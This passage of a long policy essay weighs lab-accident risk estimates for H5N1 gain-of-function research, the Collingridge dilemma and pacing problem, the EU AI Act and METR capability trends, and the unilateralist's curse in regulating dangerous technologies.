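Fouchier, whose team had done one of the H5N1 experiments, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same records but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one infection in 70,000 years of individual work. He divided this rate by ten to account for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and rule that people handle animals in pairs. He then allowed for a vaccine that prevents 65% of infections and a drug that prevents 80%. He calculated that his laboratory, with ten people working there, would have fewer than one infection in a million years.

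Fouchier lowered his estimate of the chance of spread further. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundredth as much virus, and that quarantine would reduce transmission another hundredfold. He halved the result because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. His arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about the numbers he used.

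| For one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection each year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both each year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | Fewer, but no figure |

The two sides' estimates differ about 2,000-fold for infection and 20,000-fold for spread, so the chance of spread is the largest source of disagreement. Fouchier's two factors of 100 account for a 10,000-fold difference in that chance, and his halving for ferret adaptation accounts for the remaining factor of two.

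In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed both factors. They thought clinical evidence supported a five- to eightfold reduction in infectiousness from drugs and vaccination, and found no data to support the hundredfold reduction attributed to quarantine. All of these measures also depend on someone noticing the infection in time. In 2014 a government laboratory accidentally contaminated a milder bird flu with H5N1. The staff did not know this, so the material left high containment for another laboratory, where the first laboratory's precautions could not protect people.

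Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought Fouchier read too much into the absence of viral infections. When an event has not been seen in a given number of trials, statisticians commonly put the upper limit on its rate at three divided by that number. Three divided by 2,044 is about 0.15%, so the records are compatible with a viral infection rate close to the original 0.2%. Both agreed that Fouchier's laboratory deserved some credit for its safeguards, but wanted an impartial assessor to decide how much.

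### The government's assessment

In March 2015, NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm, to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the government's biosecurity board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because it had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk with confidence.

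Gryphon concluded that an influenza virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. It found that every other combination of traits it studied would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus. A regulator could still use this comparison to decide which experiments need the most scrutiny without first settling how often laboratories have accidents.

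Gryphon did attempt an absolute estimate of the risk, which it called weak. It knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three infections had gone unnoticed, those laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, traced this result to an estimate that 2% of infections would cause a local outbreak and 20% of those outbreaks would cause a pandemic. The resulting 0.4% chance that an infection causes a pandemic is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but more than 100 times Fouchier's highest figure.

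Klotz applied Gryphon's numbers to a contagious bird flu virus in a laboratory as careful as one that handles SARS. He assumed that a pandemic would infect a quarter of the world and kill 5% of those infected. He calculated 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and remarked that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that toll. He also warned that a long interval between disasters, about 556,000 years for ten laboratories on his figures, can make an experiment sound safer than it is.

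The same caution applies to Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his estimate would imply at most about one expected death for every twenty years of work, a small risk by most standards. But it depends on several factors that nobody has measured, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk is tens of thousands of times higher.

These totals exclude theft and sabotage. Gryphon estimated that theft would add as much risk as accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus once every 50 to 200 years. That comparison is useful, but it does not predict how often such a theft will happen.

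### Three in a million

Joy described the risk taken in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and Teller later said he could dismiss the danger entirely. Joy cited no source for the figure. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that chance would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all later generations.

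Any such calculation could itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this with a standard formula from probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The actual probability of catastrophe, P(X), also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

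Suppose the Trinity calculation had a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 100 if it did. Then:

P(X) = 0.000003 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013

The risk rises from 3 in a million to about 13 in a million, and 10 of those 13 come from the possibility of a mistake. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe given a flaw. If that chance were only 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 3.1 in a million. Regulators still have to guess these probabilities, but they can use the formula to see which guess to question.

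Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on correct doses. Lipsitch and Inglesby's misprinted death toll was a mistake of this kind, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, repeated the uncorrected numbers.

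A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accepted this for ordinary risks, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. They also explained that finding a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

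This reasoning especially undermines Fouchier's estimate. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right in that case, the chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his own figure. Physicists have offered even smaller numbers than Fouchier's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes one who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that the chance of an error in such a figure is much larger than the figure itself.

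Taken too far, this kind of argument could forbid almost anything, since a critic can always imagine a flaw and a disaster large enough to justify a ban. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection does not apply to artificial intelligence, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A similar reply applies to the influenza dispute. Viruses are known to infect people and spread between them, so critics can explain how an experiment might cause a pandemic without inventing a new law of nature.

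### People who never agreed to the risk

A worker in Fouchier's laboratory knows about the virus and can refuse the job, but a pandemic would mostly kill people who had never heard of the laboratory. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) therefore applied the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They argued that experiments that endanger human life should be done only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk and safer methods can't provide those benefits.

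The Code also requires voluntary consent, which nobody could obtain from the whole world. A strict consent requirement would forbid driving too, because drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. Societies allow driving under rules that pedestrians can help to change, and pedestrians usually benefit from roads. But people in poor countries have no vote on what a Dutch or American laboratory may do, and Klotz noted that such countries might be least able to quarantine people once an outbreak began. Independent review and sharing the benefits are therefore more important.

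### Making researchers pay for the risk

The American judge Richard Posner applied economics to such dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). People take too little care when others suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Liability would make a laboratory pay for the harm it caused, and compulsory insurance would make it pay premiums before any harm occurred. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the laboratory and charge less for safer methods.

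The premium would depend on whose estimate the insurer believed. At $1 million per death, a low value by the standards of American agencies, Lipsitch and Inglesby's smallest figure would imply an annual premium of $2 billion, Klotz's about $16 million, and Fouchier's at most about $50,000. A $2 billion premium would end the research, while a laboratory might hardly notice one of $50,000. Insurance would give somebody a financial reason to find better estimates, but insurers could not set a reliable price without them.

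The larger difficulty, which Forrest had raised about nanotechnology, is that nobody could pay the claim. At $1 million each, damages for 20 million deaths would be $20 trillion. A university can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damages beyond that amount. Victims would also have to prove where the virus came from. Some scientists attribute the 1977 influenza epidemic to a laboratory accident, but Fouchier wrote in 2015 that nobody knew what had happened.

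A government could require insurance up to a limit and take responsibility for anything above it, much as the United States has long limited liability for nuclear power accidents. But the premium would then cover only the smaller losses, not the catastrophe that justified the scheme. The government could avoid this problem by collecting a charge equal to the full expected harm in advance, since nobody would then have to compensate the whole world afterwards. It would still have to choose an estimate of that harm, and paying the charge would not make an unjustified experiment acceptable.

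### The cost of not doing the research

Stopping research can also kill people. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimated that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, though most years have far fewer. If an experiment helped reduce that toll by just 0.1%, it would save an average of 2,500 lives a year. That benefit would easily outweigh the risk if Klotz's estimate of 16 deaths is right, and barely outweigh it if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is. If their highest is right, one laboratory would have to prevent almost two-thirds of all pandemic deaths to justify the risk.

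Fouchier argued that natural pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years, were much more likely than one from a laboratory. That is a good reason to study influenza, but it does not show that this way of studying it is worth an additional risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money and scientists, such as safer laboratory work, surveillance or vaccine development. The same comparison applies to the hope of unexpected discoveries, since the alternatives might produce those too.

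If a virus that spreads among ferrets would not spread among people, an accident would be less dangerous, but the experiment would also be less useful for identifying wild viruses that threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which only one in four such strains was dangerous to humans. Their risk estimate would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would pursue the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that scientists could still learn from ferrets how airborne transmission works, just as they have learned about immunity from mice.

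The case for other experiments is stronger. Gryphon judged some gain-of-function methods critical for producing a human-like coronavirus disease in laboratory animals, which scientists need to test treatments. It also thought that drug developers had to learn how coronaviruses might escape new drugs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 24% of the publications it identified on adding or removing a pathogen's functions were related to vaccines. A ban on the whole category would therefore stop not only the experiments that worried Lipsitch but also work with large benefits and modest risks.

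Nobody knows the exact risk, so a researcher is not reckless merely for not knowing it. It would be harder to excuse a researcher who ran the most dangerous experiments while relying on safety factors that nobody had tried to measure. Gryphon found very little data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories. Many of these mistakes, such as overfilling a tube, happen whatever germ is involved, so researchers could measure how often they occur with harmless materials before anyone handled a dangerous virus.

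## Rules that come too late

Even a regulator who could measure a risk exactly would have to act before the harm happened. Many critics doubt that regulators can, because technology changes faster than law. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most of a technology's harms become visible only when many people use it.
2. By then, companies, workers and customers depend on it and will resist changing it.
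3. Legislatures, agencies and courts work more slowly than scientists and engineers.
4. When people finally need a rule, it will therefore be missing or out of date.

People with opposite aims can use this argument. Someone who shares Joy's fears may conclude that society should give up a technology before it exists, while a libertarian may conclude that rules are a waste of effort. Both assume that rules are bound to come too late, a stronger claim than saying that law is usually slow.

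### The dilemma of control

The first two steps come from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. In a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote a longer version, in which he wrote that people at first know too little about the harms "to warrant controlling" a technology's development. The word "warrant" is important because somebody often suspects a harm early, but a suspicion seldom justifies an expensive restriction.

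Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but the car is very hard to change. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explained that technologies become entrenched as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then requires changing many others.

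Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help. He recommended technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. For example, many small power stations are more corrigible than a few enormous ones. According to Genus and Stirling, he studied projects whose large units and long lead times made mistakes expensive to correct, including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

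Croy objected that nobody can work out what corrigibility will cost while a technology is new. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have known what it would cost to monitor it. He argued that someone completely ignorant might as well choose a path at random. But he thought that what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects much better than those of the first cars when they were new.

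Croy's objection is strong for cars and weaker for contagious viruses. Scientists' estimates of the chance that a virus will escape and cause a pandemic may differ by a factor of 40 million, but they all know that nobody could contain it again afterwards. Collingridge's advice to ask how easily a mistake could be undone is therefore useful even to a regulator who cannot estimate how likely the mistake is.

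In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson tested the dilemma against several decades of experience and found it less severe than Collingridge had suggested. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine may be hard to understand, but chemists know what its exhaust does to the air. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but the controls did catch up. Parson added that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

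Parson treated dangerous research separately, looking at early gene splicing, experiments with contagious bird flu, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. People knew especially little about the risks in these cases because the scientists were doing something for the first time. But control over the research was unusually strong. Governments paid for much of it and could attach conditions or stop it, and the researchers belonged to small, well-connected groups that could debate the risks in detail. Parson admitted that disaster might have been avoided only by luck.

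His account weakens the second step of the argument from speed, because an experiment on bird flu does not have millions of customers to defend it. But it makes the first step more worrying, because the first visible harm from an engineered virus might be a pandemic, whereas cars did early harm that drivers and officials could learn from.

### The pacing problem

Later scholars focused on the third step, the slowness of law. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected work on what they called the pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law governing it, leaving some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland used privacy as an example and wrote that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that has already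 changed.

Courts can be slower still. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting up because they feared it could kill everyone on Earth. The court refused to delay the machine while it considered the case, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years, which would have been too late if the opponents were right.

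Peter French warned in the book's foreword that the lag would grow exponentially if people let it increase, but he offered no measurements. However, his account of the Luddites suggests that legislators can act quickly to protect a technology when its owners want them to. In 1811 these English weavers began smashing the machines that were taking their work, and they destroyed 1,100 in about three months. Within months, Parliament had made machine-breaking punishable by death.

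### Fourteen months for a biology policy

The new American policy on dangerous pathogen research came 321 days late. On May 5, 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research*, a note to clients from the law firm Lathrop GPM, put the deadline at September 2, 2025. The United States Government dated its new policy July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order, and NIH released it eight days later. Universities have 180 days to set up their review committees, which extends the full process to January 2027, twenty months after the order.

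The order had also displaced a finished rule, the 2024 policy. Institutions had already prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The government stopped research much faster than it defined which research to stop. Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would accept no more applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and told scientists with grants to halt any work that might qualify. On June 18 it gave institutions until June 30 to review all their federally funded work (Elliott, 2025). Some control therefore existed throughout the delay, but it was crude, and much of the burden fell on scientists studying tuberculosis.

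The policy was late because of administrative and political problems, not technical change. The executive order already contained almost the same seven outcomes as the final policy, but officials took fourteen months to turn that list into a working policy. The same delay could occur in a field where nothing was changing.

NIH's general safety rules for laboratories are a better example of technology outgrowing law. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing guidelines that NIH had introduced nearly fifty years earlier for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. The current version covers only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so it does not apply to a biologist who grows a dangerous but unmodified bacterium, although other rules may. The draft would cover natural germs that cause human disease,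 as well as toxins and prions, which are misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases.

The age of the guidelines is somewhat misleading because NIH has amended them. They now include synthetic molecules and have special requirements for some influenza viruses, though they still regulate a technique. Old rules can also be stricter than necessary. According to a table in NIH (2026) comparing the guidelines with the draft, the guidelines do not let a member of a university's biosafety committee approve research on the committee's behalf. The draft would allow this for several kinds of experiment, including work with well-understood cell lines, so scientists could start harmless projects sooner.

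Even this revision is slow. NIH announced it in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions, published a draft in August 2026 and invited comments until October 19. The new rules would apply six months after the final text appears. If NIH had adopted its draft unchanged on the day comments closed, the rules would have started in April 2027, nineteen months after the announcement. Much of that time goes to consultation, which helps officials find mistakes before the rules apply to every laboratory.

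### Five years for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a harder test because AI changed greatly while legislators were working on the law. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. It took more than three years to become law, and its requirements take effect in stages.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
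| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2, 2027) |

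The last two dates come from an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had proposed the amendment, which postpones part of the Act, the previous November. European legislators took about eight months to pass it, compared with more than three years for the Act itself.

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added a chapter on such models. The draft was out of date within two years, which supports the argument from speed. But a law passed quickly in 2021 would have left the chapter out, and Europe would have had to amend it. In this case slow legislation produced a better law than fast legislation would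 have, though it also left the models without those rules for longer.

### Counting the doublings

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR calculated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later readings suggest that it has recently doubled about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

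It is easy to work out how many doublings fit into a legislative process:

doublings = months elapsed ÷ months per doubling

growth = 2^doublings

The EU took 63 months from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. With a doubling time of four months, that is almost 16 doublings, or growth of about 59,000 times. With a doubling time of 196 days, it is almost 10 doublings, or about 900 times. The first figure is surely too high, because it applies a recent pace to years when progress was slower. Neither figure is very reliable, because a modest difference in the doubling time changes the result more than sixtyfold.

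Comparing two measured models is more reliable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, 61 times as long. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months. METR later corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction would leave more than five and a half doublings. In those 29 months the EU finished negotiating the Act, adopted it and brought its first duties into force.

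If the horizon kept doubling every four months after August 2026, it would be 16 times as long when the postponed duties for high-risk uses begin (four doublings) and 64 times as long when those for products begin (six doublings). The trend could also speed up or stop.

METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. So the measure had reached its limit before the Commission got its enforcement powers.

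The calculation also doesn't show that the Act is obsolete. A model that can do a task 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous, since METR's tasks are mostly in software and nobody has worked out how to convert task length into expected harm. Progress also leaves some rules unaffected. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified treatment because of how they have behaved elsewhere, makes as much sense for a powerful model as for a weak one. The doublings are a serious problem mainly for rules that depend on what models can do, because nobody drafting such a rule in 2021 could have tested it on anything like the models of 2026.

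### Rules that need less rewriting

One way to keep up is to write rules about outcomes. A limit on exhaust fumes applies to any engine, including one invented after the limit was set. The 2026 biology policy uses the same approach.

Outcome rules fail when nobody has thought of the outcome. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, so a rule written in the 1960s would not have mentioned ozone. Parson found that harms with newly discovered causes consistently took longer to control and caused more dispute than familiar ones, even when the technology was old.

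The biology policy mentions mirror organisms in a footnote, which suggests its seven outcomes didn't clearly cover them. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the footnote. He also approved of having officials judge doubtful cases one by one, because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. Judging case by case moves some of the delay from writing the rule to interpreting it, since a scientist whose project is a doubtful case must wait for guidance or a reviewer's decision.

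Legislators can also let officials change a threshold without a new law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the European Commission presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold as technology changes, although the European Parliament and the member governments may object.

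This is much faster than amending the Act, but training computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss dangerous models. It would also catch more models that have become ordinary as budgets grow. Before changing the threshold, the Commission has to know which problem is worse, and that requires good measurements of capability. METR's difficulty with measurements above 16 hours shows how quickly models can exceed what the tests can measure.

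### Expiry dates and standing regulators

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review old rules, and may make it easier to pass strict ones, because opponents know the restriction will not last forever. The 2025 executive order required something weaker, a review of the biology policy at least every four years. That may be often enough for a definition of dangerous outcomes that has barely changed since 2004. In AI, at the recent pace, there would be twelve doublings between reviews, or about 4,000-fold growth.

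Expiry dates work badly when legislators are deadlocked, as Congress was over cloning. A rule can then disappear although most people still want it, and an industry that dislikes the rule only has to block a vote to renew it. The 2025 order had a similar effect by removing one biology policy long before another was ready. A government can avoid this by keeping the old rule in force until its replacement takes effect, but then officials lose the deadline meant to make them hurry.

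Fukuyama proposed a standing regulator that could make rules as it learned. Parson recommended something similar for technologies whose risks are poorly understood. He thought governments should sometimes impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, and should be able to tighten or loosen them later. Expert bodies would need authority to decide some of what the rules covered. Parson, who cited both Joy and Fukuyama, presented this as a middle course between ineffective regulation and broad prohibition. He acknowledged that it would take some power from elected representatives and raise questions about how companies and researchers could appeal.

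A standing body can still be slow. NIH, for example, could have widened the scope of its laboratory guidelines long before 2026. Monitoring is also not enough by itself. The findings of the government's monitoring group on biology and AI could not stop anything without a further government decision.

Expert bodies may also be wrong for a long time. Genus and Stirling recall Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge blamed such errors on secrecy, on unequal funding for the different sides of a dispute, and on the dominance of a few experts in some fields. He expected experts to disagree and wanted institutions to make use of their disagreements. That would probably make a regulator more reliable, though hearing several sides takes time.

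### Who sets the speed

Governments and companies partly choose the pace of technology when they decide what to pay for, whereas in the argument from speed governments can only try to match it. NIH, for example, stopped taking applications for one kind of research within two days of an order from the president. Genus and Stirling draw a similar lesson from Collingridge, that a state wanting to keep its options open should avoid favouring a particular technology with subsidies and tax breaks.

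Competition is harder to control. Collingridge thought it narrows the choices people consider, because rivals concentrate on getting ahead with the same approach and stop looking for alternatives. A company that slows down to allow time for new rules may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is one reason some AI developers who say they want a slower pace have asked for rules or agreements that would also bind their competitors.

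Slowing research also delays its benefits. Croy pointed out that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach that gets results sooner. A government that delays a field until it has good rules must decide whether the extra safety is worth a longer wait for cures. The case for delay is strongest where a mistake would be impossible to reverse and where the people doing the work still depend on a few funders.

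That second condition may not last. Parson noted that gene-editing kits already sold for about $200, and that enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. The kits could do little at the time. But once a powerful tool is that cheap, no funder can slow its use by withholding a grant. Parson saw only two broad choices for society. It could intervene earlier, while scientists are still developing the tool, or it could "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine".

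## Rules that do not reach everyone

If thousands of hobbyists can one day design microbes at home, a rule could arrive in time and still fail because one of them ignored it. The argument from reach builds on this possibility:

1. A single person or group will be able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Many people and groups will have this ability.
3. No rule will bind all of them.
4. Sooner or later, one of those outside the rules will cause the catastrophe.

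The third statement is hard to deny. "Sooner or later" could mean a month or a thousand years, depending on how many people have the ability and how likely each is to use it.

### Two invented cases

Suppose that n actors could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that one particular actor does not is 1 − p. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. So:

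yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The average wait for a catastrophe is about 1 ÷ (n × p) years. The table applies both formulas to a small and a large group, before and after a rule stops 90% of the actors.

| Invented case | Actors | Yearly chance for each | Yearly risk | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, no rule | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 10 years |
| Small group, 90% stopped | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 years |
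| Large group, no rule | 10 million | 1 in a million | Almost 100% | A tenth of a year |
| Large group, 90% stopped | 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 year |

The rule makes the average wait for the catastrophe ten times as long in both cases, but it helps much more when the group is small. Most people might then live their whole lives without seeing the catastrophe, whereas with the large group they would probably see it within a year or two. To bring the large group's yearly risk down to 1%, a rule would have to stop 99.9% of the actors.

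These figures hold only if the people who obey the rule are as dangerous as the people who don't, which is unlikely. If 100 of the 1,000 actors in the small group account for nine-tenths of the risk and ignore the rule, stopping the other 900 would cut the yearly risk only from 9.5% to 8.6%. The outcome would be worse if Kurzweil was right that bans drive work underground.

Failing to reach everyone is a serious problem for rules against deliberate attacks, but a smaller one for rules against accidents. Even a careful, law-abiding laboratory can have an accident, and only a few laboratories do the most dangerous experiments. A rule that bound those few could remove most of the risk of accidents without restricting thousands of others.

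### How long a civilization might last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017), a physician with the California National Guard, applied the same reasoning to whole civilizations. He wanted to know whether biotechnology might explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. If E actors are each able to end a civilization, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the civilization's chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). It has an even chance of lasting about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

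For nuclear weapons, Sotos put E, the number of people able to end civilization, at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge who might be able to use some future biotechnology technique, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If 10,000 people were able to end civilization, and each had a one in 10 million chance of doing so each year, the risk would reach 1% in ten years and 50% in about 700. If all 180,000 people with five or more papers had that ability, the risk would reach 50% in about 39 years.

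The model also has a bleak implication for life elsewhere. In it, half of all civilizations die in each such period, so after 80 periods only about one in 10²⁴ would remain, or roughly one for all the stars in the visible universe.

Sotos's arithmetic is correct, but publishing papers on genetic techniques is very different from being able to end civilization. He accepted that far fewer people were engineering organisms, and E is supposed to count only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it. The 2025 trial of beginners suggests that many others would lack the practical skill. His results therefore describe what would follow if a new technique removed those obstacles, and he could not estimate how likely such a technique is.

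He also assumed that the actors are independent. But one attack might raise the risk by inspiring others, or a failed attack might lower it by frightening governments into acting. The model leaves out near misses. Sotos did allow for defences, which reduce E by taking away people's ability to cause a catastrophe, but he expected them to lag behind new kinds of attack.

The assumption that P never changes is just as doubtful, because P depends on factors such as mental illness, carelessness and war. Sotos argued that letting P vary around its average would only shorten a civilization's expected life, so his figures were a best case. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but not if P is the same for everyone and its value is uncertain.

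For example, suppose 10,000 people have the ability, and nobody knows whether the yearly chance that each will use it is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. If we use the average of the two figures, civilization has a 0.7% chance of surviving a century. But if each figure is equally likely to be correct, the chance is about 50%, because civilization would almost certainly survive if the lower figure were right. Nobody has measured P, so this kind of uncertainty is large, and Sotos's short lifespans are less certain than they look.

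### When the most optimistic team decides

A catastrophe could also start with someone who means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered groups whose members all want to do good but judge an action separately. If any member can act alone, the action will happen whenever the most optimistic member approves. In one of their examples, scientists developing an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

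The formula for many actors also applies here. Suppose 20 teams could each do an experiment that would cause more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a team could go ahead only when at least one other team agreed, the chance would fall to 26%.

Real scientists read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, so their judgements are not fully independent. If all 20 teams always judged alike, the chance would be only 5%. The curse is most harmful when an action can't be undone, such as publishing a genome or releasing an AI model for anyone to download. One person can then decide for everybody, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did when he made gene-edited babies against what most of his colleagues thought was right.

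Bostrom and his colleagues thought that people in this position should defer to the group more than their own judgement suggests. They could share their evidence, vote, or leave the decision to an institution. Dyson preferred to let scientists choose their own limits, but it matters whether they choose together. The gene-splicing moratorium of the 1970s avoided the curse because biologists decided as a group, while Joy's oath would leave the decision to each scientist's conscience. Collective decisions can also go wrong. If every team had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and much useful research would stop.

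### Private and foreign laboratories

The United States Government acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that it would need a new statute to stop dangerous gain-of-function research that is privately funded. A working group of officials will explore what laws or regulations could cover this research. According to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

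A university that takes federal money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research among its privately funded projects, and report any it finds to its main federal funder each year. The policy encourages the university to plan how to prevent or stop those projects, but does not prohibit them. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report anything, but if it ignores the government's advice on oversight, it might later have trouble getting federal grants or contracts.

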